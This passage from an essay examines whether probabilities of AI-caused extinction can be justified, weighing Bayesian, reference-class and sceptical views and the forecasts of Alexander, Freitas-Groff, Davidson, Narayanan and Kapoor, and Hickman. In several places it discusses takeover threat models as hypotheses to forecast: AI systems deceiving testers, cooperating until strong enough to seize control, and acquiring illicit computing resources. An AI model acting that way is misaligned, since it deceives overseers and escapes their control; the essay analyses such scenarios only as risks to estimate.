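Alexander then argues that good forecasters' numbers behave like chances. Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, might say that Joe Biden has a 17% chance of being impeached. Events that the team rates at 17% likely happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters and prediction markets tend to arrive at similar figures, and the figure changes with the news. An oil trader who used it would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander sees no point in refusing to call such a number the chance of the event, since anyone who insists on calling it a "shmrobability" can use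 it in the same way.

This is persuasive for impeachments, but it supports only a credence that other people should adopt, not a chance in the world itself. People often adopt an expert's credence without any theory of chance. For example, most people will give rain a probability of 0.1 if a trusted weather forecaster does.

The argument is much weaker for Alexander's own figure of 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100. Nobody can check how often extinctions happen when forecasters give them a 20% chance, and good forecasters don't arrive at similar figures. The median AI expert in the XPT gave a figure more than ten times the one the superforecasters later gave. Judging whether skill at short-range questions carries over to this one requires evidence from track records.

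Alexander's last main claim answers people who accuse forecasters of using probabilities instead of reasoning. He argues that a probability is the result of reasoning, which may be a formal model, hundreds of hours of thought, or a quick guess. Someone who mentions that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% is pointing out that some arguments have convinced a well-informed person, much as one might mention that climatologists believe in global warming. The mention is not itself an argument, but anyone who wants the arguments can read Bengio's papers.

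This is a fair answer to Gold's complaint that such figures are only "subjective credences". Bengio never presented the 20% as anything else. The comparison with climatology is less fair, because climatologists overwhelmingly agree that the world is warming, while AI researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction range from well under 1% to more than 50%. One researcher's credence is evidence, but anyone weighing it should also consider the researchers who reached very different figures from the same facts.

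### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander says that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. Most people find this absurd, and Alexander thinks that is because they already know a good deal, for example that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

The 50% comes from treating the question as a choice between two outcomes. Suppose that a person who knows nothing about AI considers three:

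- AI wipes people out;
- people survive but lose control of their future to AI for good;
- people survive and stay in control.

Each of the three possibilities can be turned into a yes-or-no question about which the person knows nothing. If ignorance always meant a probability of 50%, the person would pay 0.50 for a ticket on each, or 1.50 in total for tickets that will together pay exactly 1.

The obvious repair is the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named and criticised. Under this principle, someone with no reason to favour any of several outcomes should give them all the same credence, but the result depends on how the person lists the outcomes.

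| Outcomes on the list | Credence in extinction |
|---|---|
| Extinction; no extinction | 1/2 |
| Extinction; survival without control; survival with control | 1/3 |
| Extinction by an engineered disease; extinction by other means; no extinction | 2/3 |

The world is the same in every row. As the engineer Terrence Fine argued in 1973, someone who is ignorant about a set of alternatives is equally ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, so their ignorance gives them no reason to choose one list over another.

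Measurements raise the same problem. Suppose all you know about a square is that its sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible lengths, the probability that the sides are between 1 and 2 centimetres long is 1/3. Squares with sides in that range have areas between 1 and 4 square centimetres, out of a possible range of 1 to 16. If you spread your credence evenly over the areas instead, the probability is 3/15, or 1/5.

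Bayesians have several replies. The philosopher Roger White argues that at least one of the judgments behind such a paradox must be mistaken, because the evidence can't be balanced in both ways at once. The physicist Edwin Jaynes looked for an answer that stays the same whatever units the problem uses. For the square, his method gives 1/2. It treats the ranges from 1 to 2 centimetres and from 2 to 4 alike because the length doubles in each. Using areas gives the same answer, since the area quadruples in each range.

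These replies work best where the outcomes are symmetric. The six faces of a die have the same shape, which is a good reason to give each a probability of 1/6, but extinction and survival are not alike in any such way. Alexander's unknown process also has a symmetry, but it comes from the labels. If Alexander chose at random which group of results to call "heads", then heads has a probability of 50% even if one group is far more probable than the other, because each group was equally likely to get the name. This reasoning doesn't carry over to AI risk, because nobody chose at random which future to call "AI destroys the world".

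Not all Bayesians accept the rule that a person who knows nothing should assign equal probabilities. On de Finetti's subjective view, that person may choose 50% but is equally free to choose 5%. Others say the person shouldn't have a single number. Keynes imagined one urn with five white balls and five black ones, and another with ten white and black balls in unknown proportions. A credence of exactly 50% in drawing white seems reasonable for the first urn. For the second, some philosophers would give a range, perhaps everything from 0 to 100%, or decline to give a credence at all.

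Alexander is wrong that total ignorance requires a credence of 50%, but the rest of his defence doesn't depend on that claim. As he points out, nobody who discusses AI is totally ignorant. People know that the world has lasted a very long time and that AI is probably more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts. A credence of 10% has to come from such knowledge, and a forecaster should be able to say which facts raised it and which lowered it.

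### What coherence leaves open

Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% and the probability of no catastrophe at 99.9%, while another says 50% for each. Both sets of credences add up to 1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against either person. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the framework demands only this internal consistency and doesn't require the numbers to match reality. Hájek gives the example of a person who is certain that a particular sentence rules the universe and is still coherent.

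A bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit of 0.499 by buying a ticket on catastrophe from the first forecaster for 0.001 and selling one to the second for 0.50. This doesn't make either forecaster irrational. The philosopher David Christensen points out that a husband and wife who disagree can be exploited in the same way.

Subjective Bayesians hope that evidence will reduce disagreement. They can prove that, under certain conditions, two coherent people who keep receiving the same evidence should each be certain that their opinions will eventually merge. But this can take a long time. Suppose the two forecasters learn something that is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. The first goes from 0.1% to about 1%, and the second from 50% to about 91%, so they end up further apart. After three such independent pieces of evidence, they are at about 50% and 99.9%.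 It takes six for both to reach at least 99.9%.

The calculation also assumes that the forecasters agree about how strong each piece of evidence is, but people who disagree about AI often disagree about this too. When an AI system deceives its testers, one person may see an early sign of catastrophe while another sees an ordinary fault that engineers will fix. Waiting for evidence to settle the disagreement works particularly badly for extinction risk, because the most decisive evidence would arrive too late to use.

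Ramsey thought a reasonable opinion needs more than coherence. He also considered people's habits of forming opinions, such as seeing that a toadstool is yellow and concluding that it is unwholesome. He thought the best credence for someone with this habit is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. A forecaster who wants to judge a credence about AI in the same way has to decide which past events are similar enough to count.

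## The reference-class view: count similar real cases

Ramsey judged the habit of distrusting yellow toadstools by counting how many of them are unwholesome. Forecasters who rely on reference classes estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe similarly, from real cases rather than 100 imagined replays of history. They collect events of the same kind, count how often the outcome followed, and adjust for anything special about the new case.

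Real events include delays, accidents and lucky escapes that a forecaster wouldn't think to put in a replay. A couple who picture each stage of renovating their kitchen may expect to finish in six weeks, even though their neighbours' kitchens all took four months. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff cites a 1993 essay by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who called this use of similar cases the "outside view" and thought it much more likely to give a realistic estimate. Two people who disagree can also go through a list of past cases together, which they can't do with replays.

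Bayes' rule can also make the adjustment explicit. If the event followed in 5% of similar cases, the starting odds are 1 to 19. Evidence that is three times as likely when the event is coming as when it is not raises the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%.

### Events that look unique

In 2015 many people thought Greece might leave the euro, which no country had ever done. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the XPT's organisers, describes "Grexit" as a possible example of a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion (quoted in Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*). A forecaster could look up how often each of these had happened before.

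There is some evidence that looking for similar past cases improves forecasts. Between 2011 and 2015 the Good Judgment Project, a research team, competed in four forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Each year had 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned forecasters either to no training or to a course of less than an hour that taught them, among other things, to look for comparison classes. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Trained forecasters did better every year, by 12% in the second year and 6% in the third.

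In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used for each forecast. After the researchers adjusted for question difficulty, forecasts that used comparison classes averaged a score of 0.17, where lower is better. Trained forecasters who ticked no box averaged 0.37, and untrained forecasters 0.49. The researchers thought this showed the value of base rates even for supposedly unique events, for which "we cannot rerun history".

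The random assignment shows that the course as a whole helped. The evidence for comparison classes is weaker, because forecasters chose which boxes to tick, and those who used comparison classes may have been better forecasters anyway. Forecasters used them in only 580 of 6,714 explanations. The questions were about diplomacy, wars and elections, which have long histories, and the answers were known within months.

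### One event, many classes

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US intelligence agencies were highly confident that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Chang and colleagues calculate some base rates that the analysts could have considered:

| Reference class | Countries with the weapons | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All countries, nuclear weapons only | 8 of 194 | 4% |
| All countries, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | 26 of 194 | 13% |
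| Countries in the Middle East | 3 of 18 | 17% |

Any of these rates should have made the analysts more cautious, and Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. But Iraq had also used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and the rate among countries with that history would probably have been much higher. Iraq belonged to all of these classes, which illustrates the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the event itself doesn't determine which one to use. Von Mises's Mr X, the forty-year-old with an insurance policy, is another example.

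The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. If two classes overlap and give different rates, he advised finding out what happens in the overlap. For example, an analyst could look at the overlap between Middle Eastern countries and countries that had used chemical weapons, though it contains very few cases. Superhuman AI belongs to both the class of powerful inventions and the class of newcomers more intelligent than the beings already there. Nothing else belongs to both, so the overlap contains no past cases to study.

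In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that other accounts of probability, not just frequentism, face versions of this problem. Someone who counts equally possible outcomes has to decide how to divide them up. Someone who believes in propensities has to say which features of the set-up matter. A Bayesian who requires only coherence avoids the problem, but then any coherent number will do, and it is unclear why anybody should act on it. A Bayesian who also requires credences to match known frequencies has to say which frequencies.

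Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Iraq's probability of having the weapons was 13% given only that it was a country, and 17% given that it was in the Middle East. These figures don't contradict each other, just as a town can be 10 miles from one city and 40 from another. But an analyst still has to decide which figure to act on.

Dawid examines when the rate for a group can serve as the probability for one member. Suppose a teacher knows that 30% of a large group of students will fail an exam, but knows nothing about them individually. The teacher has no reason to expect one to fail rather than another, so statisticians would call the students exchangeable. The teacher should therefore give each student, including Karl, a 30% probability of failing. If the teacher then learns that Karl is unusually bright, 30% is still the group's failure rate but no longer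 the right probability for Karl.

Suppose 30% of students fail Statistics, while Karl fails 10% of his exams in other subjects. Either rate may be a poor estimate of Karl's chance of failing Statistics, because the first doesn't reflect his ability and the second doesn't reflect how hard Statistics is. Adding more detail doesn't lead to a single correct reference class either. An actuary estimating the risk that a man called Sam dies within a year can match him with people of the same age, sex, smoking habits and diet. Each new detail makes the group more like Sam but also smaller, until only Sam is left.

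Dawid suggests forming a personal credence from everything one knows about the case, taking into account the rates in similar groups, though the credence need not match them. A parole board might still consider only a few characteristics of each prisoner so that it can check its figures against what released prisoners went on to do. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) similarly argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case.

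Nobody can check forecasts of extinction from AI in this way. A forecaster also cannot treat AI and earlier inventions as exchangeable, because AI can make plans and inventions such as the steam engine cannot. A base rate from earlier inventions can therefore only be a starting point.

### Reference classes for AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff tried to find such starting points in 2023. The exercise concerned superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), and looked for classes that could indicate how probable human extinction was by 2070, or how much of the world's resources AGI might control. Five of the six classes gave figures for extinction:

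| Reference class | What the figure measures | Range over 50 years | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly arrived, more capable species | Share of other species or groups of species that they drive to extinction | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids | Estimated risk of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that could have seemed threatening | Estimated risk per invention, given that none caused extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
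| AI systems so far | Risk of eight billion deaths, extrapolated from past incidents | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| Cars, drugs and other products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0–59% | 2.3% |

The 67% comes from megafauna, very large animals such as mammoths. About two-thirds of their genera (groups of closely related species) died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are only one kind of intelligent animal, and other great apes don't seem to have driven anything to extinction. Freitas-Groff therefore also divided the same figure by the four genera of great apes, which gives 17%, and by the 72 genera of primates, which gives 0.9%.

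Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species class and the next most to other extinction threats. Different ways of interpreting and combining the classes gave a probability of extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The average was about 4% or about 0.03%, depending on how it was calculated. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, almost all of it from the larger number. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. Both methods are reasonable for combining estimates that differ by orders of magnitude, and the choice between them changes Freitas-Groff's average more than a hundredfold.

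The figures for control over resources were much higher, from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. These are shares of the world's resources, not probabilities of disaster. They are based on facts such as humans using about half of all land, and governments and companies (the sixth class) controlling a large part of the economy. Freitas-Groff expected the probability of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to lie between the extinction and control figures.

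About 11% of major AI companies, or one in nine, had been involved in a "critical" incident, meaning one that killed or nearly killed many people or seriously disrupted a country. From this base rate, Freitas-Groff estimated that at least one major company would have such an incident in 65% of replays of their histories. Nine independent companies with a risk of 1 in 9 each would give this result, since 1 − (8/9)⁹ ≈ 0.65. These replays are well defined, but they depend entirely on the observed rate and the assumption that the companies' incidents are independent.

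### When the event has never happened

No invention has caused human extinction, so the simple base rate is zero, but zero can't be the right forecast. Someone who has driven to work three times without an accident shouldn't conclude that accidents are impossible.

Laplace's rule, which gave 11/12 for a coin that had landed heads ten times, also applies to an event that has never happened. Suppose each trial has the same unknown probability p of producing the event, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After n trials without the event, the probability of each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The average value of p is then 1/(n + 2), which is the probability that the event happens in the next trial. This equals the event's frequency after adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without.

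If a trial is a year and there have been 200 uneventful years, the probability for next year is 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. If a trial is a major technology and there have been 20 harmless ones, the probability for the next technology is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. Both figures are based on the fact that technology hasn't wiped people out, but the first is a risk per year and the second is a risk per technology.

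The starting date matters even more. By Laplace's rule, after n trials without the event, the probability of getting through another k is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). If each year is a trial, 200 uneventful years imply a 27% probability that the event happens in the 74 years from 2027 to 2100. If the count starts roughly 300,000 years ago, when our species first appeared, the probability is about 0.025%. We can't learn much about the risks of modern technology from the Stone Age, but there is no obvious later year to start counting from.

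Freitas-Groff used a different starting assumption for earlier inventions, which gives 1/(2n + 2) instead of 1/(n + 2). For 20 technologies this is 1 in 42, about half of Laplace's figure. The estimate also depended on how Freitas-Groff counted inventions. Grouping the threatening ones into about nine broad categories gave 5%, while counting about 80 separate inventions gave 0.6%. Such a short record rules out very little. If each of nine categories had carried a 40% risk of extinction, people would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all nine.

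In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to make these choices less arbitrary. The report estimated when AGI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be, but the method could apply to other events that have never happened. AI research began in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. Laplace's rule gave a probability of 1/66 for the next year and 20% for AGI by 2036.

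Davidson thought these figures were too high because Laplace's rule, 1/(n + 2), gives a probability of 1/2 before any trials. A researcher using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% probability of arriving within a year. In a simple version of Davidson's alternative, the probability after n failures is 1/(n + X), where 1/X is the probability of success on the first trial. Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2.

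To choose X, Davidson looked at reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. These suggested a first-year probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100. With X = 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4%. Defining a trial as a given percentage increase in researchers' total work raised this to 8%, and using computing power instead raised it to 15%, because both were growing quickly, so the next 16 years contained many more trials. Davidson weighed these versions together to reach a central estimate of 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and called the choice of reference classes highly subjective.

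A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, objected that building AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" that anyone could give a sensible probability. Davidson uses the formula to spread credence over how much effort AGI might take, without claiming that research literally consists of separate trials. People can judge the formula by whether its results seem reasonable.

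The same method shows how much a record of 20 harmless technologies should lower the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction. Laplace's starting estimate of 1 in 2 falls to 1 in 22. A starting estimate of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 120, and an estimate of 1 in 1,000 falls only to 1 in 1,020. Unless the starting estimate was high, the record changes little, and the forecast mostly reflects the initial judgment of how dangerous such technologies are.

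### Is AI too different to compare with anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that base rates work well for many things. A coin's past tosses are an excellent guide to its future ones. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to estimate, but even Grexit was far less unusual than extinction caused by AI. People have compared AI extinction to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, among other things. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons provides any evidence about the main things forecasters are unsure about, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) and whether they will lose control of it.

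Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroid impacts should happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, because impacts of all sizes follow a regular physical pattern. Nobody knows of a similar pattern linking today's AI accidents to human extinction. Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from deaths in AI incidents but describes the results as very tenuous, and none of the fitted curves passed a statistical test.

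The usual reply is that similarity comes in degrees, so a forecaster can give a poor comparison a small weight instead of none. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class for AI is "a matter of degree, not kind". Some comparisons are also more relevant to loss of control than they allow. A common argument for AI risk is that almost any intelligent agent will seek resources and protect itself, whatever its goals. If so, intelligent animals should tend to dominate less intelligent ones, which we can check. Humans are a frightening example, but Freitas-Groff also cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice.

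I think this reply answers the claim that the classes are worthless, but sceptics don't have to accept any number it produces, because the data don't determine the weights.

 

Suppose a forecaster uses only the averages for the species class (6.7%) and for other extinction threats (0.005%). A 70% weight on the species class gives a probability of about 4.7%, and a 30% weight gives about 2%. Stating the weights makes it easier to see what people disagree about. A forecaster who says 50% has to explain why AI is so much more dangerous to us than new species have usually been to others. Even a 1% weight on the species class gives about 0.07%, so a forecaster who says 0.01% has dismissed that comparison almost completely and should be able to say why.

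## The sceptical view: no number is justified

Past cases don't determine how much weight each comparison deserves, and sceptics conclude that no figure based on them is justified. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, two speakers defended a blunt version of this view, arguing that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, and that AI doom has neither. Requiring earlier occurrences is too strict, since engineers can estimate the load that will break a new bridge before any bridge of that design has fallen. But a figure does need some basis, and economists were arguing about what counts as one a century ago.

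### Risk and uncertainty

Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), gives the example of champagne makers, who lose some of their stock because bottles burst. Nobody knows which bottles will burst, but the share lost hardly changes, so a producer can treat the loss as a cost, like labour. Fire insurers do the same with burning buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can't treat a possible loss this way, because there are too few similar decisions to count. Knight called the measurable kind of doubt risk and the unmeasurable kind uncertainty.

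The manufacturer may still feel 70% sure that the extension will be profitable. Knight noticed that people express such confidence as "a successes in b trials" and then treat it like any other probability, much as a forecaster does when saying "10 in 100". Knight didn't object to imaginary trials as such. If we knew how many of 100 trials would succeed, the uniqueness of the case wouldn't matter, but the manufacturer has no way of finding out.

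Knight thought the difference between risk and uncertainty was one of degree, since nothing is entirely unique. Forecasters have used this idea. Jhrosenberg and a colleague consider nuclear war nearly a textbook case of uncertainty, but think that breaking a question into pieces moves it closer to risk. This helps only partly with AI, because there are good records of how fast computing power has grown but none of whether a superhuman system obeys its makers. An estimate that multiplies a well-supported number by a guess is still a guess.

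Other economists reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Mises Wire quotes Milton Friedman's view that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities" to every conceivable event. This is close to de Finetti's idea that a person's bets reveal a credence. Knight conceded that someone facing a single decision has no practical reason to treat a measurable risk differently from an unmeasurable uncertainty. But a banker has no reason to believe that a manufacturer's probability of success is 70% just because the manufacturer acts as though it were.

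In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article defending his book of almost the same name, Keynes described roulette as not uncertain at all, life expectancy as slightly uncertain and the weather as moderately uncertain. But he wrote that "we simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention, and he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability for them.

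In 1937, two and a half years before the war began, governments had to decide how many aircraft to build, and one that thought war almost impossible had reason to build fewer than one that expected it. Keynes accepted that people must act anyway, and described how they hide their ignorance from themselves. They assume that the present will continue, they trust that current prices sum up the future correctly, and they copy the average opinion. A judgment formed by copying can look stable for years and then collapse. Forecasts of AI risk may have the same weakness. If later forecasters start from published medians and adjust them slightly, their estimates would converge without anybody having learned anything.

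### Induction, deduction and judgment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of doubt to policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that if they announced an 80% probability that aliens will land within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgment. In their view, induction fails for AI extinction because no past case is similar enough.

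Deduction can justify a probability when someone understands the process well enough to calculate it. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the probability of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do this because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and the only thing left to chance is which one.

Asteroids come nearest to this among threats to humanity. Researchers can estimate how often large impacts should happen from the record of small ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few physical assumptions, to calculate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The resulting estimates are still rough. Salotti's and Ord's differ by a factor of 300, though both put the risk at one in a million or less.

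AI forecasts can't rely on physics the way asteroid forecasts can. Some researchers estimate how much computing a human-level system needs by assuming that it must match the human brain's computing power, and then assuming a figure for that. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions much shakier than the ones about asteroids. The assumptions also concern only when such a system might arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

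Even a good model would not be enough to justify a number, because a forecaster has to allow for the model being wrong. Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million, but the forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is badly mistaken and the risk is really 5%. The overall probability is then about 0.05%, roughly 500 times the model's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the 1% and 5% estimates, neither of which came from a model.

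The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor say that an intuition must itself come from past cases or from some theory, so calling the estimate subjective only lets the forecaster avoid explaining it. When they read the XPT forecasters' reasons, they found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe people out. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that past accuracy can't justify trusting a forecaster on such rare events, because nobody can measure skill at forecasting them.

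Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander's defence of probabilities for unique events, but it doesn't answer this argument. They object to governments using forecasts of extinction, not to academics making them or companies using them. Someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because people can ignore them. But a government that forbids companies to release AI models openly disadvantages people who would benefit from those models, so it must be able to explain why. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

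They also doubt that officials understand the figures. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her outlook as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label. The danger is greatest when someone multiplies a figure by billions of lives. In Gowers's calculation, a 0.1% reduction in risk saves eight million lives. If the true reduction is ten thousand times smaller, it saves 800, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

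The argument from legitimacy is strong against a ban that rests on one person's 10% estimate, but weaker as a defence of doing little. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Elsewhere in the essay, they place the burden of evidence on people who call for policies that restrict freedom, but that principle doesn't show that restrictions would raise the risk.

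### Hickman's reply

Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and previously for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied on behalf of forecasters in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make claims about the future themselves, such as that some policies would help even if the risk is "negligible". They have a view of the probability, so Alexander's objection to vague phrases applies to them too.

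Numbers also let people compare how they would react to news. Hickman imagines one person who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% probability and raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second had given it 80%, so they raise theirs only to 10.2%.

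The first person's figures are inconsistent. If the overall probability of extinction is one in a million and the probability of the attack is 1%, then the probability of extinction given the attack can be at most one in 10,000. Otherwise the futures containing the attack would alone bring the total above one in a million. So the person either underestimated the original risk or is overreacting to the attack. Nobody could have caught this if the person had said "negligible" before the attack and "a bit worrying" after it.

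Hickman uses the war in Ukraine as evidence that forecasts help even without a clear reference class. Metaculus opened a question on 11 December 2021 about whether Russia would invade before 2023. The community's forecast was 34% four days later, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. Readers could follow the forecast as it changed and later see who had been wrong.

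This is one question, and it favoured forecasters because satellites could photograph the troops, Russia had invaded neighbours before, and the answer came within three months. Hickman's case for accountability on AI therefore relies on nearer questions, arguing that people who keep being surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they call the danger hype. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts if the question is precise. They still disagree with Hickman about whether being right about next year's AI systems is much evidence of being right about extinction. Hickman also concedes that the exact spread of p(doom) figures matters less to officials than knowing which events would come before a catastrophe.

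### When the evidence fits both theories

Another critique, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), accepts the whole Bayesian method, imagining a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power, and still concludes that no single number is justified. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same value for it, given the evidence. The risk from asteroids is canonical because every new observation of the sky is evidence about it, which moves people with different starting points towards the same answer.

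Suppose one theory is that AI systems will cooperate with people until they are strong enough to take over, and then do so. The rival theory is that they will keep cooperating. One forecaster gives the takeover theory a credence of 10%, and another gives it 0.1%. A year passes without a catastrophe. If a quiet year had a probability of 99% on either theory, the ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.99/0.99 = 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each forecaster's odds by this ratio, so their credences would stay at 10% and 0.1%, even after ten more such years.

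If a quiet year were half as probable under the takeover theory as under its rival, five quiet years would cut the first forecaster's 10% to about 0.35%. The sceptical argument therefore depends on whether the two theories predict the same history so far.

One commenter thought that a lack of precedent doesn't make a probability unknowable. If intelligent aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor saw one the size of the Moon heading towards them, they could use physics to judge how likely they were to go extinct. Arguments about AI likewise involve algorithms, economics and politics, and there is already a great deal of evidence about all three. The commenter thought a patient enough reasoner could use that evidence to overwhelm any starting opinion.

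The critic replied that the aliens agree about how meteors work, while people disagree about how AI would or wouldn't cause a disaster. Unlimited computing power can't supply evidence that nobody has. Any theory about the far future can also include the most accurate available account of the present, so two theories can fit everything observed so far equally well and still predict different long-run outcomes.

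This is true of theories built that way, but people rarely hold theories with so little connection between present and future. Those who fear a takeover usually expect early signs, such as systems that deceive their testers. Even weak evidence adds up. Fifty independent observations, each only 1.1 times as probable on the takeover theory as on its rival, would raise a credence in the takeover theory from 0.1% to about 10%. A likelihood ratio of exactly 1 is a special case, and the critic doesn't show that it applies to AI.

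The essay's better argument is that people may disagree even about whether an observation should raise or lower the estimate of risk. Suppose a new AI model finds a large number of unknown software flaws. Someone who thinks AI abilities are growing faster than our means of controlling them will raise their estimate. Someone who expects governments to respond to the scare may lower theirs. Their opinions can then move apart as evidence accumulates. The suggested remedy is for opponents to agree beforehand on an event that would precede a catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. One example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. Suppose both agreed that this had a 50% probability by some date if the takeover theory is true and 5% otherwise. Someone who gave the theory a 10% probability would then raise it to about 53% if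 the event happened, and lower it to about 5.5% if the date passed without it.

Another objection is that every workable definition of the event must misclassify some futures. Nobody can confirm that humanity has lost its potential permanently by watching for a finite time, since a recovery might come later. This is a fair objection to estimates of "existential catastrophe". The Forecasting Research Institute's cut-off of a million years, for example, would wrongly count a civilisation that recovered just afterwards as a catastrophe. But the objection hardly applies to the question of whether the population will fall below 5,000 by 2100.

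### Doing without a single number

The critic concludes that the evidence narrows the probability to a range. A range is more honest than a single number, but someone who says "between 0.1% and 50%" still needs a rule for acting on it. An article in Lawfare recommends maximin, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad, and treats AI as a prime case for such precaution. Maximin needs no probabilities, but without them it gives no way to choose between policies whose worst outcomes are equally bad. For example, halting AI research might prevent a takeover but also prevent a cure for a future plague, and the worst case could be extinction either way.

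*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks instead what probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. If the answer were 1%, someone who estimates the risk at 3% and someone who estimates it at 30% could agree that it is too high. Someone who estimates it at 0.1% would disagree, so we still need a rough estimate, though a much rougher one than p(doom) discussions usually involve.

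Scenarios are meant to help when we can't even list the possible outcomes. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls this ignorance, and separates it from uncertainty, where we can list the outcomes but not their probabilities. *'We simply do not know'* deals mainly with uncertainty. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think that AI has put analysts in a state of ignorance and that they should begin by imagining specific disasters.

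Carpenter and colleagues propose an AI version of an exercise for American insurers. In the original, a government programme asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, scattering radioactive caesium over a stated area. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. In the AI version, one team would write equally detailed stories, and separate underwriters would estimate each story's probability and cost. The team would publish the results and start again, so that over time fewer disasters would remain unimagined.

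This reintroduces probabilities, but for smaller events. An underwriter may find a particular attack on a power grid easier to judge than "doom", because some of its steps resemble things that have happened. But the Atlanta exercise required estimates of losses, which insurers know how to calculate, whereas the AI proposal also requires probabilities, which are harder to estimate. The support for the proposal so far is a mathematical model that assumes people remember every story and record it in enough detail. Adding up the stories also leaves out disasters nobody has thought of, so the total can't replace an estimate of extinction from all causes.

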